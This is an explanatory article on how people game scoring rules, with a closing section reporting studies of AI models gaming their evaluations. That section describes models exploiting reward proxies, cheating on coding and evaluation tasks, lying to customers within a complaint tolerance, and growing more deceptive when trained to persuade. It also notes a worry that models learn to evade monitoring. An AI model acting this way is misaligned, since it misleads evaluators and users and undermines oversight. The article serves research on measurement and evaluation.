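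Keeping a scoring rule secret protects its accuracy only if people can change their scores without changing what the rule is meant to measure, and can't discover the rule in some other way. Secrecy serves the public only if the decision-maker's interests are close enough to the public's. Even then, transparency doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang et al., 2022), which Cofone and Strandburg cite, finds that publishing an algorithm may improve its predictions even when gaming takes little effort.

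### A bar that qualified people have to game to reach

A designer who can't make gaming costly can raise the standard instead. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta (2022) found that the best test may rely on "productive falsification", in which gaming improves the resulting decisions. They explain the idea further in *Score-based mechanisms* (2024).

In the earlier college admissions example, qualified members of the advantaged group have true scores of at least 60. Acceptance is worth 1 and each point of falsification costs 0.05, so members will falsify by at most 20 points, and a bar of 80 accepts all the qualified members and no one else in the group. Qualified members with true scores below 80 have to falsify to get in.

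The alternative is a falsification-proof rule, under which nobody gains by submitting a false score. For example, the chance of acceptance could rise steadily from 0% at a score of 60 to 100% at 80. Each extra point of score would then raise the chance by five percentage points, and the value of that increase would equal the cost of faking the point.

| True score | Chance of acceptance, bar at 80 | Spending on falsification, bar at 80 | Chance of acceptance, falsification-proof rule | Net gain under either rule |
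|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 100% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 75 | 100% | 0.25 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 85 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Applicants are equally well off under both rules, because the effort of falsifying replaces the risk of rejection. The judge does better with the bar, which accepts every qualified person.

If the highest possible score is 100, the method works only while each point costs at least 0.025 to fake. Below that cost, someone with a true score just under 60 would be willing to fake a score of 100, so the judge has to reject some people who submit the top score. At a cost of 0.02 per point, the judge could accept 80% of them. That chance would be barely enough for someone with a true score of 60 to falsify, and too low for anyone with a lower score. At a cost of 0.005, the judge could accept only 20%. This rule keeps out every unqualified person, but a judge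 who minded rejecting qualified people more might prefer to let a few unqualified ones in. If falsification costs nothing, the judge can't separate qualified people from unqualified ones.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that checking claims helps most when a feature predicts well, is easy to fake and has a maximum value that stops the judge from raising the threshold far enough.

Raising the bar also works less well if people differ in how easily they can falsify, because qualified people who find it hard will miss out. Some falsification also does damage. Perez-Richet and Skreta mention doctors who treat patients more intensively to move them up the waiting list for an organ, and a higher bar could lead to more unnecessary treatment. They note that falsification-proof rules avoid such harms and don't burden applicants.

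### Tests with several parts

When a judge has two standards, the order of the tests affects how hard they are to pass. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, give the example of a bank that must satisfy a liquidity rule and a leverage rule. If the regulator tests liquidity first, the bank can acquire more liquid assets, pass, and then sell them to improve its leverage ratio for the second test. It can't do this if the regulator applies both tests together.

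In their model, the cost of a change is the distance between the old and new positions on a graph with one attribute on each axis. Suppose the minimum standards for liquidity and leverage are straight lines that meet at 45 degrees, with the qualified banks in the narrow wedge between them. A bank sits on the liquidity line, one unit from where the lines meet, and fails the leverage test. Moving to the nearest point on the leverage line costs 0.71 but takes the bank below the liquidity line. Meeting both standards at once costs 1. If passing is worth 0.9, the bank passes when the liquidity test comes first, because it can then move to the leverage line for 0.71, but it doesn't try when it faces both tests together.

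Qiu and Shan study a judge who wants to accept as many qualified applicants as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. They find that the best design depends on whether applicants fake their attributes or really change them.

If applicants can only fake, the judge should set standards stricter than the true requirements and apply them one after another in a fixed order. Faking is harder when the tests are simultaneous, but some unqualified applicants would pass even simultaneous tests set at the true requirements, so the judge needs stricter standards under any procedure. Stricter standards also shut out some qualified applicants, and sequential tests, which are easier to pass, let more of them back in.

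If applicants really change, the judge should set the standards at the true requirements and test both attributes together. Anyone who passes then meets both standards and is qualified. If the judge tested one attribute at a time, the bank could pass each test without ever meeting both standards at once. Under mild conditions, testing in a random order also works, because an applicant who doesn't know which test comes first may prefer to prepare for both.

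These results suit regulators, who may consider approving an unsafe bank far worse than rejecting a sound one. A judge who considered both mistakes equally bad could choose differently.

### Tests spread over time

*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who gradually learns whether a new worker on probation is good or bad. A good worker always makes an effort. A bad worker can avoid effort or bear a cost to imitate a good worker. The employer chooses how quickly evidence of good work (a pass) or bad work (a fail) arrives. A pass leads to a permanent job and a fail to dismissal.

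If the tests are too informative, the bad worker imitates the good one and the employer learns nothing. The model implies that the bad worker will not imitate as long as

λ_G(H − V) + λ_B(V − F) ≤ c.

Here λ_G is the rate at which effort produces passes, λ_B is the rate at which lack of effort produces fails, and c is the cost of imitation per unit of time. The bad worker values a permanent job at H, dismissal at F and staying on probation at V. The cost of imitation therefore limits how fast the employer can learn.

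Suppose a permanent job would make the bad worker 8 better off than staying on probation, dismissal would make them 2 worse off, and imitating a good worker costs 1 a month. An employer who looks only for good work can produce at most one pass every eight months on average. An employer who looks only for bad work can produce a fail every two months, because dismissal would hurt the bad worker less than a permanent job would help them. If the cost of imitation halves, the average waits double to 16 months and four months.

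Cetemen and Dilmé find that the employer almost always looks for only one kind of evidence at a time. It looks for fails when staying on probation is worth little to the bad worker, and for passes when it is worth a lot. If the employer uses probation, it gives permanent jobs only to good workers and dismisses only bad ones, but takes time to decide. Looking for passes makes bad workers wait longer, and looking for fails makes good workers wait longer. If imitation is easy and probation is expensive, the employer hires or dismisses the worker immediately without testing, and may get it wrong.

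An employer that could commit to a policy in advance would keep the tests equally intense throughout. If it was looking for fails, it would keep withholding a permanent job even after a long period without a fail had made it almost certain that the worker was good. Without that commitment, it would eventually offer the job. A judge who gives a manipulable score less weight than the data justify must similarly be able to commit to a policy.

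### When today's rule changes tomorrow's gaming costs

So far the rule has changed while the direct cost of gaming stayed the same. But a rule also creates demand for ways to game it, which can change their price. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. In later years, demand for test preparation and its price both fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

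A test that a college drops and later reinstates could therefore be easier to game than before. With the quadratic costs used earlier, if a few years of low demand halve the cost of preparation, each student adds twice as many points when the test returns. But higher demand does not always make preparation more expensive, because it can also attract new tutors and lead to better techniques.

Alhanouti and colleagues model this as a two-stage decision. A college chooses how much weight to give each part of an application this year. It knows that the weights will affect next year's gaming costs, but not exactly how, so it considers a range of possible costs and chooses the weights that do best in the worst case. Next year it observes the new costs and chooses again.

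The researchers compared this approach with one that ignores the effect on future costs, using simulated data and data based partly on real admissions statistics. The forward-looking college was less accurate in the first year but made up for it in the second. Some of the gain came from preparing for uncertainty, and some from steering costs to make gaming harder. The researchers built the link between weights and costs into the simulations, so the results show how a college could use such a link but not how strong it is in reality.

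### Fake followers and platform enforcement

A platform's efforts to raise the cost of gaming can increase gaming. *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts* (Huang and Liu, 2025) models an influencer whose content is either high or low quality. Informed consumers can tell which it is, but the rest see only the number of followers, which the influencer can inflate by buying fake accounts. Enforcement raises the price of fakes, but it also annoys genuine users, for example by making them prove more often that they aren't robots.

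This annoyance loses a low-quality influencer more informed followers than a high-quality one. Suppose there are a million consumers, half of them informed, and high-quality content is worth up to 1 to a consumer and low-quality content up to 0.5, depending on taste. If following someone takes 0.1 off that value, a high-quality influencer in the model has 450,000 informed followers and a low-quality one has 400,000, so the low-quality influencer has to buy 50,000 fakes to look the same. If stricter enforcement raises the loss to 0.2, the numbers fall to 400,000 and 300,000. The low-quality influencer then has to buy 100,000 fakes, and will do so as long as their price hasn't risen too far.

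A higher price eventually stops the imitation, but the number of fakes may rise first. Suppose the gap stays at 50,000. Suppose also that, compared with an influencer people are sure is low-quality, one whose quality they can't tell earns $3,000 more, and one they are sure is high-quality earns $8,000 more.

| Price of a fake follower | Who buys | Number bought |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | The low-quality influencer | 50,000 |
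| 5 cents | The low-quality influencer | 50,000 |
| 7 cents | The high-quality influencer | about 64,000 |
| 10 cents | The high-quality influencer | 30,000 |
| 16 cents | Neither | 0 |

When fakes cost more than 6 cents each, the low-quality influencer would have to spend more than $3,000 on 50,000 fakes just to look average, which isn't worthwhile. But passing for high-quality would be worth $8,000, which buys about 114,000 fakes at 7 cents each. The high-quality influencer therefore buys about 64,000 to stay out of reach. At 16 cents, $8,000 buys only the 50,000 fakes needed to close the original gap, so the high-quality influencer no longer needs to buy any.

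Teaching people to judge content can have a similar effect. If the informed share of consumers rose from 50% to 70%, the original gap would grow from 50,000 to 70,000, and a low-quality influencer would have to buy more fakes to look the same.

Consumers can't tell which influencer is better when fakes cost 5 cents, but they can at 7 cents, even though there are more fakes. The number of fakes is therefore a poor measure of whether enforcement is working. The model holds content quality fixed, so it doesn't show whether influencers would make better content if fakes cost more.

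Huang and Liu find that a platform interested only in profit wouldn't enforce at all. When uninformed consumers can't tell the two kinds of influencer apart, more of these consumers follow influencers, and the platform earns more from advertising. A platform that also cares about consumers may enforce enough to separate the two kinds, but tends to enforce less than consumers would like. Once they are separated, better detection technology can benefit both the platform and consumers, because it makes fakes more expensive and causes genuine users less trouble.

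## AI systems as the optimising agents

AI developers train models to score well on proxies, such as automatic tests of a program or ratings from another model, so models can game those proxies too. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, a term *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses for cases where an AI system exploits the mechanism that rewards or measures its work. Because a model feels no effort and has no money of its own to lose, the main candidates for its gaming cost are how hard the behaviour is for the model to discover in training, how much computation it takes and what penalties developers attach to it.

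### What gaming costs a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Training can't reinforce a shortcut that the model never tries. If a model tries a shortcut once in 10,000 attempts on average, the shortcut has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts. If the model tries it once in 100, it is almost certain to appear. Each time the shortcut succeeds, training makes the model more likely to use it again.

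A shortcut may also be hard for a model to carry out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with judges that favoured superficial features of an answer. In all but one run, once the model had started exploiting the judge's bias, its use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% over the next 100 training steps. In the exception, the judge favoured a strict format, which the researchers suspected their small model found hard to produce. When they asked the model directly for each kind of answer, its success rates differed widely. This fits their explanation, but the explanation rests on a single exception.

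Reinforcement learning may make gaming much more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this comparison suggestive and warns against generalising from it, because such rates depend heavily on the tasks and the test set-up.

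Computation resembles human effort in that everything a model writes uses some of it. But computation affects what a model learns only if it is limited or training deducts points for using it. Suppose a model scores 1 for passing a test and loses 0.1 for every 1,000 words of reasoning. An honest solution that takes 6,000 words scores 0.4, while a shortcut that takes 1,000 scores 0.9. Without the deduction, both score 1 and training favours neither.

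Penalties in training work much like a lender's checks. Suppose a model scores 1 for success, 0 for failure and −1 for getting caught cheating, and has a shortcut that always succeeds unless it is caught. If the model can solve the task honestly 30% of the time, training favours the shortcut until checks catch it more than 35% of the time. If the model can solve the task honestly 80% of the time, catching the shortcut just over 10% of the time is enough. A model that is better at the real task therefore needs less checking.

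Penalties can also teach a model to avoid detection rather than to stop gaming. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says that much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to evade monitoring.

The analogy with human effort is weaker once training ends. A job applicant has to spend time on every tailored letter, but a model that has learned a shortcut can reuse it without rediscovering it, and so can every copy of that model. A warning also imposes no penalty on a trained model, and can change its behaviour only through what the model has already learned about such warnings.

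### Experiments that make gaming harder or riskier

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests whether models game a task less often when gaming is harder. Five models each played a word-guessing game 30 times at each of six levels, with a hidden shortcut that was harder to find at each successive level. Gaming became steadily less common as the shortcut became harder to find. Two models used it every time at the easiest level and never at any other, much like the loan applicant with linear costs, who switches completely from one route to another.

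This is good evidence that difficulty reduces gaming, but the models could have either stopped looking for the shortcut or looked and failed. Models that game less also don't necessarily play better.

A threat of detection can also reduce gaming. In *Truthgate* (2026), one of Anthropic's Claude models cheated on 22 of 60 coding tasks without a notice of monitoring and on 8 with one. The notice stopped it from cheating on 15 tasks, but it started cheating on one other. No honest solution could pass these tasks, so the notice could reduce cheating but could not help the model solve more of them.

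*CheatBench* (2026) finds that reminders such as "Don't cheat!" can substantially reduce cheating but don't reliably prevent it. Agents cheated no less often in runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. This doesn't contradict the result for the monitoring notice, because suspicion wasn't randomly assigned and may be more common in the situations that most tempt agents to cheat.

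Wording can affect how much agents cheat even when the cost of gaming stays the same. In one *CheatBench* task, cheating fell sharply when researchers asked agents to show their chess ability against other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess programs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents saw a record of a teammate's cheating. An honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced cheating, but in a separate experiment a note in the record did not.

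Models can also respond badly to penalties that would restrain a rational agent. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies AI merchants that can make false claims and lose reputation when customers complain. Because honest merchants also get some complaints, the rule tolerates a certain number. If honest sales draw complaints at a rate of p_false, false claims draw them at a rate of p_det, and the rule tolerates a rate of p_false × (1 + m), a merchant can escape any penalty while making false claims in a share of sales equal to

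m × p_false / (p_det − p_false).

If p_false is 5% and the rule tolerates 7.5%, m is 0.5. A merchant can then lie in 3.3% of sales if customers detect 80% of lies, or in 10% if they detect 30%. In the paper's calculations, a merchant that exploits this tolerance perfectly causes consumer harm of 0.023 at 80% detection and 0.088 at 30%. But a language model told to exploit it lied 47% to 77% of the time. Its reputation collapsed and the harm was 0.24 to 0.35, so exploiting the rule badly can harm consumers more than exploiting it perfectly.

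### When evaluation covers only part of the work

In applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training, Wang and Huang assume that a task has several dimensions of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the AI model responds to the evaluation, and that it has a fixed budget of computation. A dimension is worth w to the developer and earns a reward of r if measured. The model acts as if the dimension's weight were

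measured: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured: (1 − λ)w.

Here λ, the "alignment gap", measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goals, drives the model's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing what a model does with and without evaluation.

Suppose a developer wants programs that pass their tests and are easy to maintain, but can measure only whether they pass. Passing and maintainability are each worth 1 to the developer, the model earns a reward of 1 for passing, and quality on each is the square root of the computation the model spends on it.

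| Alignment gap (λ) | Computation spent on passing tests | Computation spent on maintainability | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

Proposition 1 generalises this example. Whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation leaves something out, the model puts too little effort, or at best the ideal amount, into what the evaluation misses, and total value falls. The result follows almost directly from how the paper defines the weights. The loss would not occur if the model fully shared the developer's goals, or if the evaluation covered everything with the right weights.

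The computation budget is fixed, so a higher reward for one kind of work reduces the computation spent on the other. With a λ of 0.5, tripling the reward for passing tests cuts the share spent on maintainability from 20% to 6%.

The model has no separate cost of gaming. "Hacking" here means neglecting unmeasured work, so Proposition 1 doesn't show what happens when gaming gets easier.

Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, which divides the model's weight on a dimension by the developer's. They claim that a measured dimension gets too much effort only if its index is above 1. But in the example, passing tests has an index of exactly 1 and still gets 80% of the computation, instead of the ideal 50%, when λ is 0.5. Because the budget is fixed, whether a dimension gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others.

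Proposition 2 assumes that each tool an AI agent uses adds a dimension of quality, and that many pairs of tools add another because their outputs have to work together. If every pair adds one, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who could check five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only 10% with 100.

The paper concludes that hacking grows more severe without limit as agents gain tools, but this doesn't follow from falling coverage alone. The next table extends the example above to many equally valuable dimensions, with λ at 0.5. In the middle column, each measured dimension earns a reward of 1. In the last column, the developer divides a fixed total reward among the measured dimensions.

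| Share of dimensions measured | Loss with a fixed reward per measure | Loss with a fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If the reward per measure is fixed, the loss shrinks when coverage is very low, because there is little measured work to draw effort away from unmeasured work. Wang and Huang's conclusion holds only if the pressure on the remaining measures grows as coverage falls.

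Wang and Huang include a cost of gaming only in their paper's conjectures, where a model can use computation to make its work harder to evaluate, leaving less for the work itself. They suggest that a model with little computation would not do this, but that a model with plenty might, because extra computation improves its work less and less. More capable models could then produce worse results. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their proof is incomplete.

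### Training models to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 audience members with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose one.

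El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored deception by comparing each message with its source and flagging misrepresentation or disinformation. Each score is the average of three runs. Human reviewers agreed with most of the labels in a sample of 100.

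The paper's main results are a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the two engagement figures come from the same model and training method. The rises in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so the 6.3% rise in sales means the audience preferred the trained model's message 56.3% of the time.

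| Task | Model and method | Gain over untrained model | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
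| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Disinformation on social media rose sharply, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is only about three more pitches in 1,024, and in two of the three checks GPT-4o flagged the same share before and after training. Deception can also rise with almost no gain in success, as when rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misrepresentation in sales by 57.1% but its success by less than 0.1 points.

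El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18.0%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average. The link between competition and deception therefore seems to depend on the task and on what the audience likes.

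Human readers of Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to real readers, but not that deception caused it.

The study doesn't vary the cost of deception, so it can't isolate the effect of that cost. Audience members saw the messages but not the sources, and the training imposed no separate penalty for a false claim. The models were instructed to be truthful, but their reward didn't depend on whether they were. Researchers could measure the effect of the cost by training the same model with audiences that check different shares of its claims. El and Zou note that real users might use outside knowledge to penalise fabrication.

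### Competing for search rankings

Ranking competitions let researchers watch models respond to one another. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, ran competitions in which four or five language-model agents each edited a short document to raise its position for a search query. The agents could see the previous rankings and their rivals' documents, but not the ranking method. The researchers told them to stay close to their original documents. Each competition covered 30 queries and lasted 30 rounds.

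The agents' documents became increasingly alike. In a competition between five agents based on Google's Gemma model, only about half the documents were still distinct by the end. Agents based on Meta's Llama model produced documents that were more alike than those of students who had played a similar game for seven rounds, and the agents' wins were more evenly shared. The most successful student in each game won 2.62 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for the most successful agent.

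It is less clear whether agents gained by copying the winner. Mordo and colleagues cite earlier game-theoretic work in which copying is a good strategy for authors who don't know the ranking method. In their own competitions, new winners increasingly resembled the previous winner, but that would also happen if all the documents were becoming more alike, even if copying didn't help. When the researchers told every agent not to copy, the top documents were slightly less relevant and of slightly lower quality in most rounds. That comparison shows how copying affects the results as a whole, but it doesn't show whether an agent gains by copying when its rivals don't.

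Human raters generally judged the agents' top documents to be of higher quality than the students'. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of the three raters considered an agent's document valid rather than spam or stuffed with keywords, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for a student's. The agents' documents were slightly less relevant, though. In the competitions with five agents, quality tended to fall slightly over time.

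In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) went further and trained agents to win such competitions. They trained a model on pairs of documents to favour the higher-ranked one. In games with five agents, where an agent would win 20% of rounds by chance, the best trained agent won 60% of rounds against agents based on other models and 75% against untrained copies of its own model. Training on documents from simulated competitions worked much better than training on documents that a model had written without competing, after which the same model won only 29% of rounds against agents based on other models.

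This training didn't visibly reduce the relevance or accuracy of the agent's documents. In the first round, they were significantly more relevant than its rivals' documents, although the gap had narrowed by round 30 as the rivals improved. In most rounds, they were also more faithful to the original document. The ranking method scores how closely a document's meaning matches the query, so making a document more relevant may have been an easy way to raise its rank.

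However, some of the advantage was probably specific to the ranking method. When the researchers tested the agent on three other methods, its win rate fell from 60% to between 27% and 29%. If its documents had simply been more relevant, it should have kept more of its advantage.

How hard it is for an AI agent to game a ranking also depends on what it knows about the ranking method. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) found that an agent was better at raising a document's position when the same language model powered both the agent and the search engine. Search engines were also less reliable at putting relevant documents first when human-written and AI-written documents were mixed than when all the documents were of one kind. On a scale where 100 is ideal, one type of search engine scored 92.6 with human documents, 91.8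 with AI documents and 90.1 with a mixture.

None of these competitions varied the cost of gaming. They also concern legitimate editing, where it is often unclear whether a change improves a document or only its rank.

### How much cheating can distort a measurement

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much gaming can distort a measure of ability. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

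| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks, although the longest tasks in the test take people about a day. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

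METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Based partly on other test results that OpenAI shared, it believes that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which prevents a model from gaining by it. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. If two models are equally able and one cheats more, this rule can rank that model too low, while counting cheating as success can rank it too high. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so changing it could alter the ranking.
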